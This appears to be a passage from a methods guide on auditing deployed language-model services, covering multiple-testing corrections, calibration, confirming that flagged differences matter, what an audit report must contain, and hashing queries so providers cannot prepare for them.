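Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints are altered, and the audit has 77% power and a 1% false-positive rate. On average, it flags 38.5 altered endpoints and 9.5 unaltered ones, so about 80% of flags are correct. If only ten endpoints were altered, 44% of flags would be correct. With 50 altered endpoints and a 5% false-positive rate, 45% of flags would be correct.

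An auditor can correct for the number of tests by lowering the limit for each p-value. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of even one false flag below that level, but it makes real differences harder to detect. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and detects at least as much. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false flags among all the flags, at least when the tests are independent. It compares the $i$th smallest p-value with $i\alpha/m$ and flags every endpoint up to the last one within its limit. For five tests at $\alpha=0.05$:

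| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni flags one endpoint, Holm flags two, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. Bonferroni or Holm suits a public accusation, where one false flag can damage an honest company. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, since the auditor will examine each flagged endpoint again.

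A corrected test still needs same-against-same calibration. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which audits how models respond to different personas, ran its corrected test on data sets built from real answers but without the effect it tests for. The expected false-positive rate was 5%. Across 12 settings, the actual rate ranged from 3.5% to 9.0%, and only the highest was clearly above 5%.

### Confirming that a difference is real and matters

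A small p-value shows that chance is a poor explanation for a difference, but not that the difference is large. If one model says yes to a question 50% of the time and another 51%, 100,000 answers from each will give a p-value below 0.00001, even though few users would notice the difference. One of the 37 changes detected by Chauvin and colleagues may have been this harmless, since the tokens' names changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues suspect a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

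The auditor should turn each flagged difference into a specific claim and test it on new answers. Counting can be enough to test a claim about style, as when Kempf and colleagues counted table syntax in answers from two Gemini versions. To test whether a service has become less capable, the auditor can give it and the baseline the same new problems and compare how many each solves. Gao's distance would be a poor substitute for this test because it is only loosely related to accuracy.

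For a clinical model, the auditor can test a reported step at age 69 by asking for predictions for the same patients with their age set to 68 and then to 70. The test needs no medical records, and a program can run it for every problem on a long list. Liu and Yang recommend having a language model propose problems and a program check them before a person reads them.

Before the new measurement, the auditor should decide how large a difference would matter. A rise in harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.5% may justify action, while a change of the same size in the use of tables would not. The result should include both rates and an uncertainty interval for the difference between them. If a finding cannot be measured directly, such as that a model was trained on confidential documents, it remains an inference until someone checks the developer's records.

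### What the report of an audit must contain

Many publications omit details that others would need to repeat the work. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Pape and colleagues found 9,018 machine-learning papers that ran language models locally. Of those that released no code, only about 36% named the software that ran the model. Someone repeating an audit needs at least the following:

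- **The service:** the provider, the exact model name, and the date and time of every query, since the service may change.
- **The queries:** the full text, the system prompt and chat template, the sampling settings, the length limit and the number of repeats.
- **The baseline:** the exact weights or the dated earlier answers. For weights, the report should add the precision, the software version and the processor.
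- **The analysis:** the reference representation with its settings, the distance, the test or classifier, the threshold, and every comparison the auditor made, including those that found nothing.
- **The checks:** the false-alarm and detection rates, the kinds and sizes of planted differences, and the number of independent models behind each rate.
- **The raw answers:** every reply, including refusals and errors, with the code that analyzed them.
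- **The plan:** what the auditor decided before seeing any answers, and every later change.

Liu and Yang published their models, answer key, prompts, replies, tool calls and code. They also list seven amendments to their plan, which they recorded five seconds before the first run. The record was in a private repository, so outsiders have to trust its dates. A public registry would have avoided this.

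Another party can check the calculation exactly by rerunning it on the saved answers. API-TAIL, for instance, scores answers one at a time with fixed settings, so the same answers always give the same result. Repeating the queries tests the current service, which the provider may have changed since the audit. If the second audit disagrees with the first, the saved answers help show whether the service changed or the original auditor made a mistake.

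Publishing the queries lets a provider prepare for them. An auditor who wants to reuse them can instead publish a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the full list) and give the list to a second auditor in confidence. When the first auditor releases the queries, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the list has not changed.
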